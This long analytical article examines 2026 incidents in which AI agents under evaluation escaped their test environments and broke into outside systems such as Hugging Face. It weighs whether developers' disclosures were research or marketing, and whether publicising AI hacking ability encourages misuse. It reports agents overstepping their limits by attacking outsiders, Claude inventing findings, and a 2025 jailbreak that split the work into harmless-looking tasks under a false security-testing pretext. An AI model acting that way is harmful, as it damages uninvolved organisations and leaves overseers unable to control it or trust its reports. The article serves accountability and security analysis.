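Anthropic's case is milder still. On 9 October the company published an account of some of its agents' unwanted activity on websites, without naming the sites. Two people told The New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, and the department did not process them. Anyone can open that form, so the agents did not bypass any access restrictions. The same behaviour could have caused more trouble on a form whose submissions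 take effect immediately.

### How complete are the firms' own lists?

| Case | When it happened (2026) | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
| RubyGems | 5 May to 18 June | RubyGems' security team, 12 May; outside researchers and The Wall Street Journal linked it to OpenAI in September |
| Medicare statistics | 18 June | Public by 6 October; OpenAI had notified the government |
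| Wikimedia | From about 12 May | Wikimedia, by 7 October |
| State Department | Date not public | Anthropic, 9 October, without naming the site |

OpenAI's public list of incidents was incomplete when the company published its technical report on Hugging Face in August. Outsiders without access to any of OpenAI's logs then published reports on the wiki and RubyGems incidents a week apart. The visits in June suggest that OpenAI knew about the wiki incident and did not disclose it. The RubyGems investigation was still under way in mid-September, which fits better with OpenAI not having found that incident, or not having looked for it.

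Anthropic's experience suggests another reason, which is how serious an incident must be for a company to count it. When Anthropic widened its search of transcripts, it found nothing as serious as the four break-ins. The visa forms are consistent with that result, because a search for serious intrusions can overlook a clumsy use of a public form.

The same problem affects the largest number in circulation, the tens of thousands of episodes that Axios has reported AI firms were examining. These are not confirmed breaches, and the total means little without a definition of an episode. The German wiki could be one episode or, if every post counts, about 18,000. The visa forms could be one or 20. Most of the episodes may be no worse than those forms, so the figure does not mean that tens of thousands of organisations were hacked.

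The outsiders' searches are also biased towards sites that keep public records of who changed what, which is why they found agents on wikis and in a package library. Even those records have gaps, since DSE Wiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters and some deleted pages can't be recovered. An agent that reads private files on a company's server leaves no public record for volunteers to find. Searching old wikis would not have uncovered the Medicare intrusion, and the public learns of cases like it only if the developer or the victim notices and discloses them.

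## Were the disclosures research or marketing?

The disclosures were both research and marketing. Hugging Face and outside investigators confirmed the main facts of the July break-in, and the developers admitted embarrassing details. But the developers also used the announcements to present their models as exceptionally capable and to recommend AI as the defence. This matters because the public often has only the seller's account of what a model did.

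### The charge

When an AI developer admits that its model broke into a well-known technology company, the admission can help sell the model, whereas a recall for faulty brakes doesn't help sell a car. Customers learn from it that the model is good at hacking, and some of them want that skill for testing their own defences.

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He thought it distracted from the real story, that OpenAI had reduced its models' guardrails, run them in poor sandboxes and failed to watch them closely enough. Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, thought both companies came out of it suspiciously well, because OpenAI could show off a frightening ability while presenting itself as responsible, and Hugging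 Face could promote open collaboration.

Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, objected to the idea of an AI "going rogue" because it shifts blame from the company to the model. OpenAI does not use the word "rogue" in its statement, but it attributes nearly every action in the attack to the models and hardly mentions the people who set up the test.

Anthropic drew the same suspicion when it disclosed its own incidents nine days later. Constellation Research wrote in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* that it was hard not to see the post as marketing. One of the firm's analysts, Chirag Mehta, parodied its message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Constellation also saw a hint of a sales pitch in Anthropic's remark that its most recent model had stopped once it recognised a real target. When Anthropic later replayed the run, the results undercut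 that flattering remark.

Willison (2026) quotes a different criticism from the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believed that an open-weight model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have carried out this kind of escape and attack. Ptacek added, "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes." He wasn't accusing anyone of marketing, but if he is right, the incident mostly showed how weak the sandbox was, and OpenAI was wrong to present it as evidence of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

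Some details support Ptacek. Alderson writes in *The first known runaway AI agent* that package stores like the one OpenAI used are built to control which packages engineers install, and that several will fetch arbitrary websites if an administrator allows it. Hugging Face is also unusually exposed because it runs code and models that strangers upload. But OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems and kept the attack going for days, and Ptacek did not report a test of his belief. Running a 2025 model against a copy of the same network would settle the matter. If the older model succeeded, that would undermine OpenAI's boast, but the greater concern would be the risk to everyone else, because anybody can download such a model.

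### The defence

Alderson's full title asks whether the incident was "a very bad marketing stunt", as most of the commentary he had seen claimed. He concludes that it wasn't. Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI's admission and did not know then whose model was responsible. If the two companies had planned a campaign to make open-weight models look unsafe, Hugging Face probably wouldn't have said that it needed such a model to investigate the attack. Alderson also couldn't think of a worse headline for OpenAI than one about a dangerous AI escaping from a lab.

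Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it was not a PR stunt"), quotes the AI safety educator Robert Miles, who wrote that a product that goes out of control and commits felonies "is obviously not a marketing pitch".

These replies refute the idea that OpenAI staged the attack. They are weaker against Hutchins, who accepted that the attack was real but objected to how OpenAI had presented it. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the staging claim ridiculous. He finds the complaint about presentation slightly stronger, but doubts that any benefit to OpenAI outweighs the damage of showing that it can't control its models.

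That damage was considerable. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after somebody had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Within days, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed a law under which large AI companies must be able to switch off their strongest models, and a lawsuit followed. Newton also pointed to OpenAI's own safety policy, which commits it to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. AI safety experts thought the attack met the definition of "critical". A company seeking publicity would be unwise to choose an event that might oblige it to stop developing its product.

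Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, supplied a friendly quotation for OpenAI's statement. But four days later he asked OpenAI to release the attack's details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports.

The strongest argument in OpenAI's defence is that outsiders could check its story. OpenAI did not invent the attack, whatever it hoped to gain from its statement. Hugging Face had its own logs, and METR and Redwood Research read the agents' transcripts, though only within limits that OpenAI set. Independent researchers later found some of the agents' material on the public internet.

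OpenAI deserves only modest credit for volunteering the information. Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose because Hugging Face had already gone public. Anthropic's review was more voluntary, since none of its victims had come forward, but it began only after OpenAI's admission. Jack Clark of Anthropic praised OpenAI for another post, about safety problems in its internal use of models, and said there were "many counter-incentives" to publishing such things, as Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. Clark works for a competitor, so his praise carries some weight, although Anthropic also benefits when people give companies credit for admitting problems.

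Google and OpenAI probably regarded some of these incidents as embarrassments rather than good advertising, because they did not publicise them. Google could have announced its three cases in the summer, when its rivals were getting front-page coverage, but it waited until a newspaper found out. OpenAI kept quiet about its agents' takeover of the German wiki. Gemini's password guessing and the wiki spam may have been poorer advertisements than a zero-day, but Hugging Face, not OpenAI, made the impressive case public.

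### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic had faced much the same accusation eight months earlier. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four.

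People chose the targets and built a framework, a program that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to Claude. Each job looked harmless on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, tried credentials and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy, using mostly ordinary open-source tools. The framework paused at certain points for a person to approve the next stage.

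#### Eighty to ninety per cent of what?

Anthropic said Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. In one of its examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude's share of that time is at least 86%, so the figure is plausible for that part of the operation.

Anthropic was not consistent about what the 80 to 90% figure measured. The report attributes 80 to 90% of "tactical work" to Claude and 10 to 20% of "total effort" to the humans, as if the two were the same. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath to Congress in December that the figure was a share of the work "that previously required humans to do" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

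Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that building the framework used in the campaign was the hardest part and that people had done it (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). If "total effort" includes that work, the 10 to 20% attributed to humans looks too low. Klein also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. That estimate is also rough, but it is more informative for defenders than the percentage.

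Anthropic's shorter post on the case used stronger language than Klein did, calling the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security, which called Graham to testify, used "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its headline for *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The committee's wording fits Anthropic's evidence better.

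The short post also overstated Claude's speed, at first putting it at thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in all, "often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower. By then the wrong figure had appeared in the press, including in TechRepublic's *Anthropic: China-Based Hackers Used Claude to Automate Global Cyberattack*. CyberScoop also overstated the attack, reporting that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, when 30 was the number of targets.

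#### The missing indicators

Security specialists complained most that Anthropic had left out indicators of compromise, which reports on an intrusion normally include. These are traces that other defenders can look for, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or fingerprints of their files. With a list of them, Pell's could search its own records and learn whether the same group had attacked it. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that without one, possible victims had no way to check.

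Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on and described techniques that existing tools already detect. A consultant who posts as Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes him and notes that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier in its own report on hackers using AI. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence (*AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*).

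Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told Congress the same. This answers part of the complaint, because the companies best placed to block the attackers may have had what they needed. But private sharing didn't help organisations outside those agreements, or readers trying to decide whether the report was accurate.

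Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign at all. But she wanted to know where the model had failed, how often people had stepped in and which tasks AI had really sped up. Most of this information would have been of little use to attackers, so the need for secrecy is a weak excuse for omitting it.

Anthropic also disclosed little about how it had identified the group. Klein mentioned similarities to earlier Chinese operations and said the hackers kept office hours, took weekends off and paused on a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he could not reveal. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch it, and suggested the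 group wanted to be seen. The attribution may well be right, but outsiders cannot verify it.

#### Doubts about motive and ability

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He had a stake in this because Meta released open-weight models. Anthropic's report does not call for restricting such models. The security specialist Daniel Card called the affair a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

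Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make the models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", TechRadar reported in *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90% figure hard to accept because people had to correct Claude's mistakes. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the doubters were missing the point. He said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the individual attacks were trivial and that the worrying part was how far AI had coordinated them.

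Wilkes has the stronger argument. After the incidents of 2026, it is hard to claim that agents can't carry out the steps of an intrusion with little help. But Beaumont's complaint is as strong as before, because later attacks by other models can't show what Claude did in September 2025.

Anthropic also wrote in the report that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have credentials that did not work or secrets that were already public. A pure advertisement would have left this out, because it made the model look less capable and gave sceptics some of their best evidence.

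### A model too dangerous to sell

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and limited its release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

The restriction cost Anthropic more than publishing a report would have, because it gave up sales to everyone else. It also implied that the product was too dangerous to sell widely, which is about the most flattering claim a developer can make. Restricting access would have made sense if the danger was real, but it would also have been good publicity if Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, so an observer can't tell from the restriction alone whether it had.

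Anthropic's record gave some grounds for suspicion. According to The Stack, Jason Clinton, then the company's security chief, boasted in 2024 that its Opus model could find complex flaws in source code with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton responded that he had been writing for a broad, non-expert audience.

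Stories about Mythos also grew as people passed them on. According to Straight Arrow, the Associated Press reported in June that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, and people soon asked whether it had hacked the National Security Agency. The analyst Shoshanna Cox joked that, to reach computers with no outside connection, Mythos "would first need to drive itself to Fort Meade, then find parking". Her objection to the rumour is fair, but it doesn't contradict the AP report, because a model can find flaws in a system if the system's owner runs the model on it.

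Glasswing's results should be easier to check than the espionage report. When a participant fixes a flaw and it gets a CVE number, outsiders can judge how serious it was. While a flaw remains secret, they have to rely on what Anthropic and its partners say.

The incidents that summer involved a later model, Mythos 5, and are weak evidence for the claim of exceptional skill, since the model got in with leaked credentials in one case and failed in the UK tests. They do suggest that Anthropic had reason to be careful with such models, though more because they were reckless than because they were skilled. Limiting who can buy a model also does not stop it from attacking outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

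### How the firms worded it

OpenAI titled its statement of 21 July "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title omits the fact that one partner's models had broken into the other. OpenAI went on to call the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

"Unprecedented" was reasonable as a description of the incident's scale, but wrong as a claim that it was the first of its kind. Claude, Gemini and one of OpenAI's own agents had broken into outside systems earlier in the year, though OpenAI may not have known about any of these cases on 21 July. Delangue later used the word against OpenAI, writing that an unprecedented event "deserves an unprecedented response", by which he meant the computing power and the details.

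The phrase "an even more capable pre-release model" had a stronger promotional effect, intentionally or not. Alderson concluded that the model was almost certainly GPT-6. Axios wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a quick release of the model that had just hacked Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI clarified that it had never meant to release the model, correcting a misunderstanding that had made its next product sound formidable.

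By August the developers were using duller language. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) collects several of their statements. OpenAI wrote that "a testing-environment misconfiguration allowed models to access the public internet". Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", naming who made the mistake but placing it outside the company. In July, Anthropic had described a misunderstanding "between us and our evaluation partner", accepting part of the blame.

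OpenAI's first statement used active verbs to describe the models' skill (they "identified", "chained" and "inferred") but the passive voice for the company's own decision about its safeguards, which "were intentionally not enabled". The passive voice is not a reliable sign of evasion, however. OpenAI admitted with the word "intentionally" that it had acted on purpose, and it wrote its most misleading sentence in the active voice: "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally."

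OpenAI and Anthropic also used their disclosures to make the case for buying AI. OpenAI encouraged defenders to apply for "trusted access", a programme that gives approved users fewer restrictions, and announced that Hugging Face had joined. In its espionage report, Anthropic justified continuing to release models that spies could misuse by saying that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". The argument has some merit, since Hugging Face's staff did need a language model for their investigation. But both companies have an obvious commercial interest in making it, since the models they sell for defence can also be used to attack.

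The chip maker Nvidia also found a use for the incident. A week after OpenAI's admission, it launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations, including Hugging Face, to promote open AI tools for security. Newton thought the alliance was mostly a lobbying effort.

The developers' first announcements named none of the victims of the intrusions during tests except Hugging Face, and the espionage report named none of the targets. The developers had a decent reason to withhold names, because naming a company with weak security could invite more attacks on it. But withholding them also makes it hard for victims to contradict the developers. Hugging Face had named itself, and it was able to publish a much fuller account than OpenAI had.

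### Telling research from promotion

Readers can't see a company's motives, but they can look for five things in a disclosure.

The most useful evidence for telling research from marketing is the kind others can check, such as logs, indicators or an outside review, because its value doesn't depend on the author's motives. The next most useful is an admission that hurts the firm. "Our model is dangerously capable" is a weaker admission because it can also serve as praise, but a company gains nothing by revealing that its staff saw an alarm and let the test continue, as OpenAI did in August.

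Corrections matter more when they make the story less flattering. A victim's consent shows decency more than accuracy, because the victim may have its own reasons to like the published version. A sales offer on the page is the easiest sign of marketing to spot, and it should make a reader check the adjectives and totals more carefully, but it doesn't make the facts false.

| Disclosure | Evidence others can check | Admissions that hurt the firm | Corrections | Victim's consent | Sales offer |
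|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on espionage, November 2025 | Hardly any in public; indicators went to partners | Attackers fooled Claude, and Claude invented findings | Attack speed, the next day | Not known; no victims named | Recommends AI for defence and calls Claude crucial |
| CodeWall on McKinsey, March 2026 | No published proof, though McKinsey made repairs | None of note | None known | McKinsey edited the draft, according to CodeWall | Invites readers to become customers |
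| OpenAI on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face's logs, then an outside inquiry | Lost control of its models; in August, missed warnings | Several, mostly unflattering | Hugging Face supplied a quotation | Invites defenders to apply for access |
| Anthropic on Irregular's tests, July 2026 | Little at first; METR's review came later | Its models attacked outsiders, and it had not noticed | Judged its models more harshly in September | Not known; no victims named | No direct offer in the passages quoted above, but the newest model comes out best |

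CodeWall's post comes closest to plain advertising. It includes an offer to customers and no damaging admission, though the flaw it describes was probably real. OpenAI's statement is the best supported of the four, even though it looks promotional when read alone, because Hugging Face and the outside inquiry supplied evidence that OpenAI did not control. Anthropic's two disclosures looked about equally hard to verify when they came out. Anthropic later re-examined the 2026 incidents and published results that made its models look worse, but the public evidence for the espionage campaign is still thin.

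A mixed motive therefore affects the credibility of some parts of a disclosure more than others. Readers can believe OpenAI's admission that its agents broke into Hugging Face almost without further proof, because OpenAI had little reason to make it falsely. The claims "unprecedented", "80 to 90%" and "our latest model stopped" deserve much less trust until someone outside the company has tested them.

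A company's motive for disclosing incidents also affects which ones become public. Anthropic searched its transcripts widely and published what it found, so it has acknowledged more break-ins than Google, which announced nothing. Counting announcements would make Anthropic look like the more dangerous developer, but part of the difference comes from how hard each company looked and how much it chose to disclose.

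## Does publicising AI hacking ability encourage misuse?

Publishing a working hacking tool clearly helps attackers, and so does publishing the details of a flaw before people have fixed it. There is much less evidence that announcements like OpenAI's July statement cause attacks, and they contain little that an attacker could use. AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn of 2026, after a summer of such announcements, but by then attackers also had a new free tool and cheap, capable models to run it.

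### Four routes to misuse

Publicity does harm most directly when it teaches a technique. A thief who could not have found Pell's invoice flaw can use it if somebody publishes where it is and how to trigger it. This risk comes from the technical passages of a disclosure rather than the headline figures. Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report revealed a little about technique by describing how the attackers split their work among copies of Claude.

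A disclosure can show that an attack is possible without explaining how to carry it out. In May 2026 Google announced that it had stopped a criminal group from exploiting a zero-day the group had found with a language model. O'Brien (2026) reports in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* that Google did not name the group, the model or the vulnerable product. Criminals reading the news learned only that others had found a zero-day this way, but that might be enough to make them try. Claims about speed and price, such as CodeWall's statement that the attack on McKinsey cost $20, have the same effect.

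Somebody may also release a tool. This goes further than an explanation, because people can run a tool without understanding it.

Last, publicity may make breaking in seem acceptable, or at least ordinary. The psychologist Robert Cialdini has argued this about misconduct in general. For *Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues marked pieces of petrified wood in an Arizona national park where visitors were stealing it, and put up signs. People took about 8% of the marked pieces when the sign stressed that many past visitors had taken wood, but under 2% when it asked them not to take any. By the same logic, a headline saying that every big developer's models break into companies could do harm that a plain condemnation would not.

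CodeWall comes closest to applying this idea to AI hacking when it predicts, without presenting it as a warning, that agents choosing and attacking their own targets will become normal. Tourists who take souvenirs are a poor model for ransomware gangs, who don't need reassurance that crime is acceptable. The argument is more plausible for people already close to breaking the rules, such as a startup that wants attention and can point to others that got funding after hacking a famous company.

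### The case for publishing

The oldest argument for publishing flaws is that it makes companies fix them. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from a US clearing house for flaws and from a public database. They found that, at any given moment, a software maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix once the flaw was public. Under coordinated disclosure, the threat of publication alone provides much of this benefit.

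Publicity also puts pressure on AI developers. Anthropic searched its own transcripts only after OpenAI's admission. OpenAI tightened its testing controls even though some of them would slow its research, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Mawson's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026) reports that in late September California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents. None of this would have happened if Hugging Face and OpenAI had settled the matter privately.

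Defenders can also prepare better when they know what happened to others, and Hugging Face's experience with safeguards is the best example from 2026.

#### When safeguards block the defenders

Hugging Face's staff turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after safeguards on commercial models blocked their investigation. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours rather than the usual days. Because the company ran the model on its own machines, it also avoided sending the credentials in the attack log to anyone else.

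Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before an attack happens. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

In this case the attacking agents ran without production filters, while the victim's investigators could not get past the filters on the models they tried.

Developers usually answer with a programme like OpenAI's trusted access. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face joined that programme only after the attack. Such programmes help companies that apply in advance, which a bakery chain probably won't think to do. Running a large open model isn't an obvious solution for a small company either. One commenter on Hugging Face's post doubted that small organisations had the hardware, and another replied that it "does not cost a fortune".

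This episode supports publishing. Other companies got useful advice, while attackers learned almost nothing because they already knew that some models refuse less than others. The episode also shows a drawback of the main alternative to secrecy, which is to discuss a model's ability openly but restrict who can use it. Safeguards that can't tell investigators from attackers hold back investigators who follow the rules.

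### What happens after a flaw becomes public

Researchers have studied the technique route for about twenty years. Attacks usually increase once a flaw is public. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used records of the files that 11 million computers had downloaded to find when malicious files exploiting known flaws first appeared. Attackers had been using 18 of the flaws before they were disclosed, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

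That result covers only flaws that somebody was already exploiting, and it does not separate the effect of technical detail from that of the announcement. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) came closer to separating the two in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, which compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but it did not change the total number of attacks.

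So detail seems to affect mainly when attacks happen and who suffers them. That still matters a great deal, because a shop that needs three weeks to install an update is safe from an attack in the fourth week but not from one in the first. (People don't choose at random which flaws to disclose fully, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.)

Releasing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on decoy computers for *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* Attacks jumped when a software maker fixed a previously secret flaw, then declined. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so a company can't avoid the problem by releasing a fix and saying nothing.

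Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and that major suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If that pattern still holds, this was a bad time to publish attack details early.

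These studies are about particular flaws. They can't show whether attackers take encouragement from hearing that an AI system broke into Hugging Face.

### ARTEX

The evidence on released tools is more recent and more direct. ARTEX is a free program that turns almost any language model into a hacking agent. The user describes a goal in words, and the program's agents carry out the steps. It was built for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that a Chinese security engineer put it on GitHub in August. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) dates the release to July.

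Criminals adopted ARTEX within weeks. According to the FBI's November alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), malicious use had begun by August. Attackers used ARTEX to steal about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. They also used it in an attack on ConnectWise, an IT management software company, which led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customers' accounts. The FBI adds that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complicated attacks on several targets at once.

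On 8 October the developer said that malicious users had abused ARTEX, denied responsibility for their crimes, and withdrew the tool. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version was on sale. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that 1,465 machines were running publicly visible ARTEX control panels in early November. A broader count, relayed by ThreatRoundup, found 8,427 such panels in data from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool.

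This is the closest the autumn's evidence comes to showing a publicity effect. The tool spread most after the news of its abuse, when its original source was gone. But many of the new panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, who had good reason to try a widely discussed tool. A popular program would also have kept spreading without headlines. The panel count supports the claim that taking a tool down doesn't stop its spread, but it is weaker evidence of why people wanted it.

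According to the FBI's analysis, ARTEX can run Claude and GPT, but attackers mostly connected it to versions of DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model. It was capable enough, cheap, and readily complied when they described the work as penetration testing. Attackers could also avoid paying for a model by stealing access to someone else's. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal customers' credentials for AI services, then using the stolen access to find more credentials.

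ARTEX shows the harm that can follow when someone releases an attack tool. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google did not release attack tools when they disclosed their summer incidents, so the harm from ARTEX is not evidence against those disclosures.

### Anthropic's record of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop lists a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. According to Mawson, AI agents in the Russian-aligned campaign rebuilt the attackers' malware whenever security software detected it.

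The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* has a heading that fits these cases well, "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". It says the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The report included only one case of misuse of Mythos, the model family whose hacking ability had made headlines since April, and that case was distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

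This suggests that attackers chose models they had access to rather than ones they had read about. The news about Mythos might still have had an indirect effect by prompting someone to see what Opus could do. Anthropic can also describe only the misuse it catches among its own customers.

An earlier analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 helps explain why tools matter so much. Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers stood out for how well they coordinated the model's work across an attack, and no longer for their technical skill. ARTEX gives its users much of that coordination ready-made.

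### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed them to what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs like ARTEX built for authorised testing. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the effects on victims ranged from outages to attackers taking over systems. The attackers relied on known weaknesses, but they worked faster and more persistently, and at low cost. The agency says good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

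Three weeks earlier, UK officials were warning of a coming surge, but experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of flaws AI was finding. The agency may have needed time to recognise a rise that had already started. It has not published a count, so outsiders cannot tell how large the "marked" rise is.

Japan did publish a count of personal information leaks, which companies there must report to a regulator within three to five days of discovering them. According to preliminary figures in *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, the regulator received 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. It received 830 of the 2,094 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from an average of about seven a day in the previous six months.

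That is an extraordinary jump in reports, but one break-in can produce many of them. If attackers get into a cloud service, every company that keeps customer data there may have to file its own report. In November, a break-in at one marketing tool affected hundreds of Japanese companies, according to *A Wave of Data Leaks in Japan* (Allen, 2026). The October total may contain similar clusters. The figures also don't show how many of the attackers used AI, though *Double Trouble* says experts suspect it in many cases.

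News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* offers a local explanation too. It argues that Japanese companies used to be difficult targets for foreigners because of the language, and that AI has removed this protection. If that is right, Japan would have seen a steeper rise in attacks than other countries regardless of what anyone published about AI hacking.

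On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to all such tools. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) refers to campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. (The title follows a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not say how many attacks there had been or which American agencies the attackers had targeted. The US agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

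The string of American technology outages in mid-November began around the time of the FBI's first alert, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found that nothing connected them to the tool, so they should not count as part of this evidence.

Together, the British, Japanese and American reports make it very likely that AI-assisted attacks rose, but they are far too rough to show by how much.

### Why the dates can't settle it

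The rise followed the disclosures, as one would expect if publicity encouraged attacks, but it also followed several other changes. Reports in Japan passed 200 a month in July, the month OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. ARTEX came out in July or August. Throughout the year, open models improved and criminals could buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Any of these could have caused a rise in the autumn.

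Publicity can also affect how many attacks are labelled "AI-assisted". After a summer of news about rogue agents, a company that suffers a fast, noisy attack is more likely to suspect AI and say so. Part of the increase in attacks with this label could therefore come from victims recognising AI involvement that they would have missed a year earlier.

The kinds of attack are more informative than the dates. If attackers had learned new techniques from the summer's disclosures, they should have used them in the autumn, for instance by targeting package stores or the systems that process datasets. The NCSC instead describes agents trying every familiar weakness in whatever a victim has connected to the internet.

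Johnson quotes an example from Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an agent to find a way in, without suggesting a method. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, the same type that CodeWall's agent used at McKinsey. The attacker didn't need to learn the technique from a blog post, because the agent could already carry it out. For this kind of misuse, releasing tools therefore matters more than teaching techniques.

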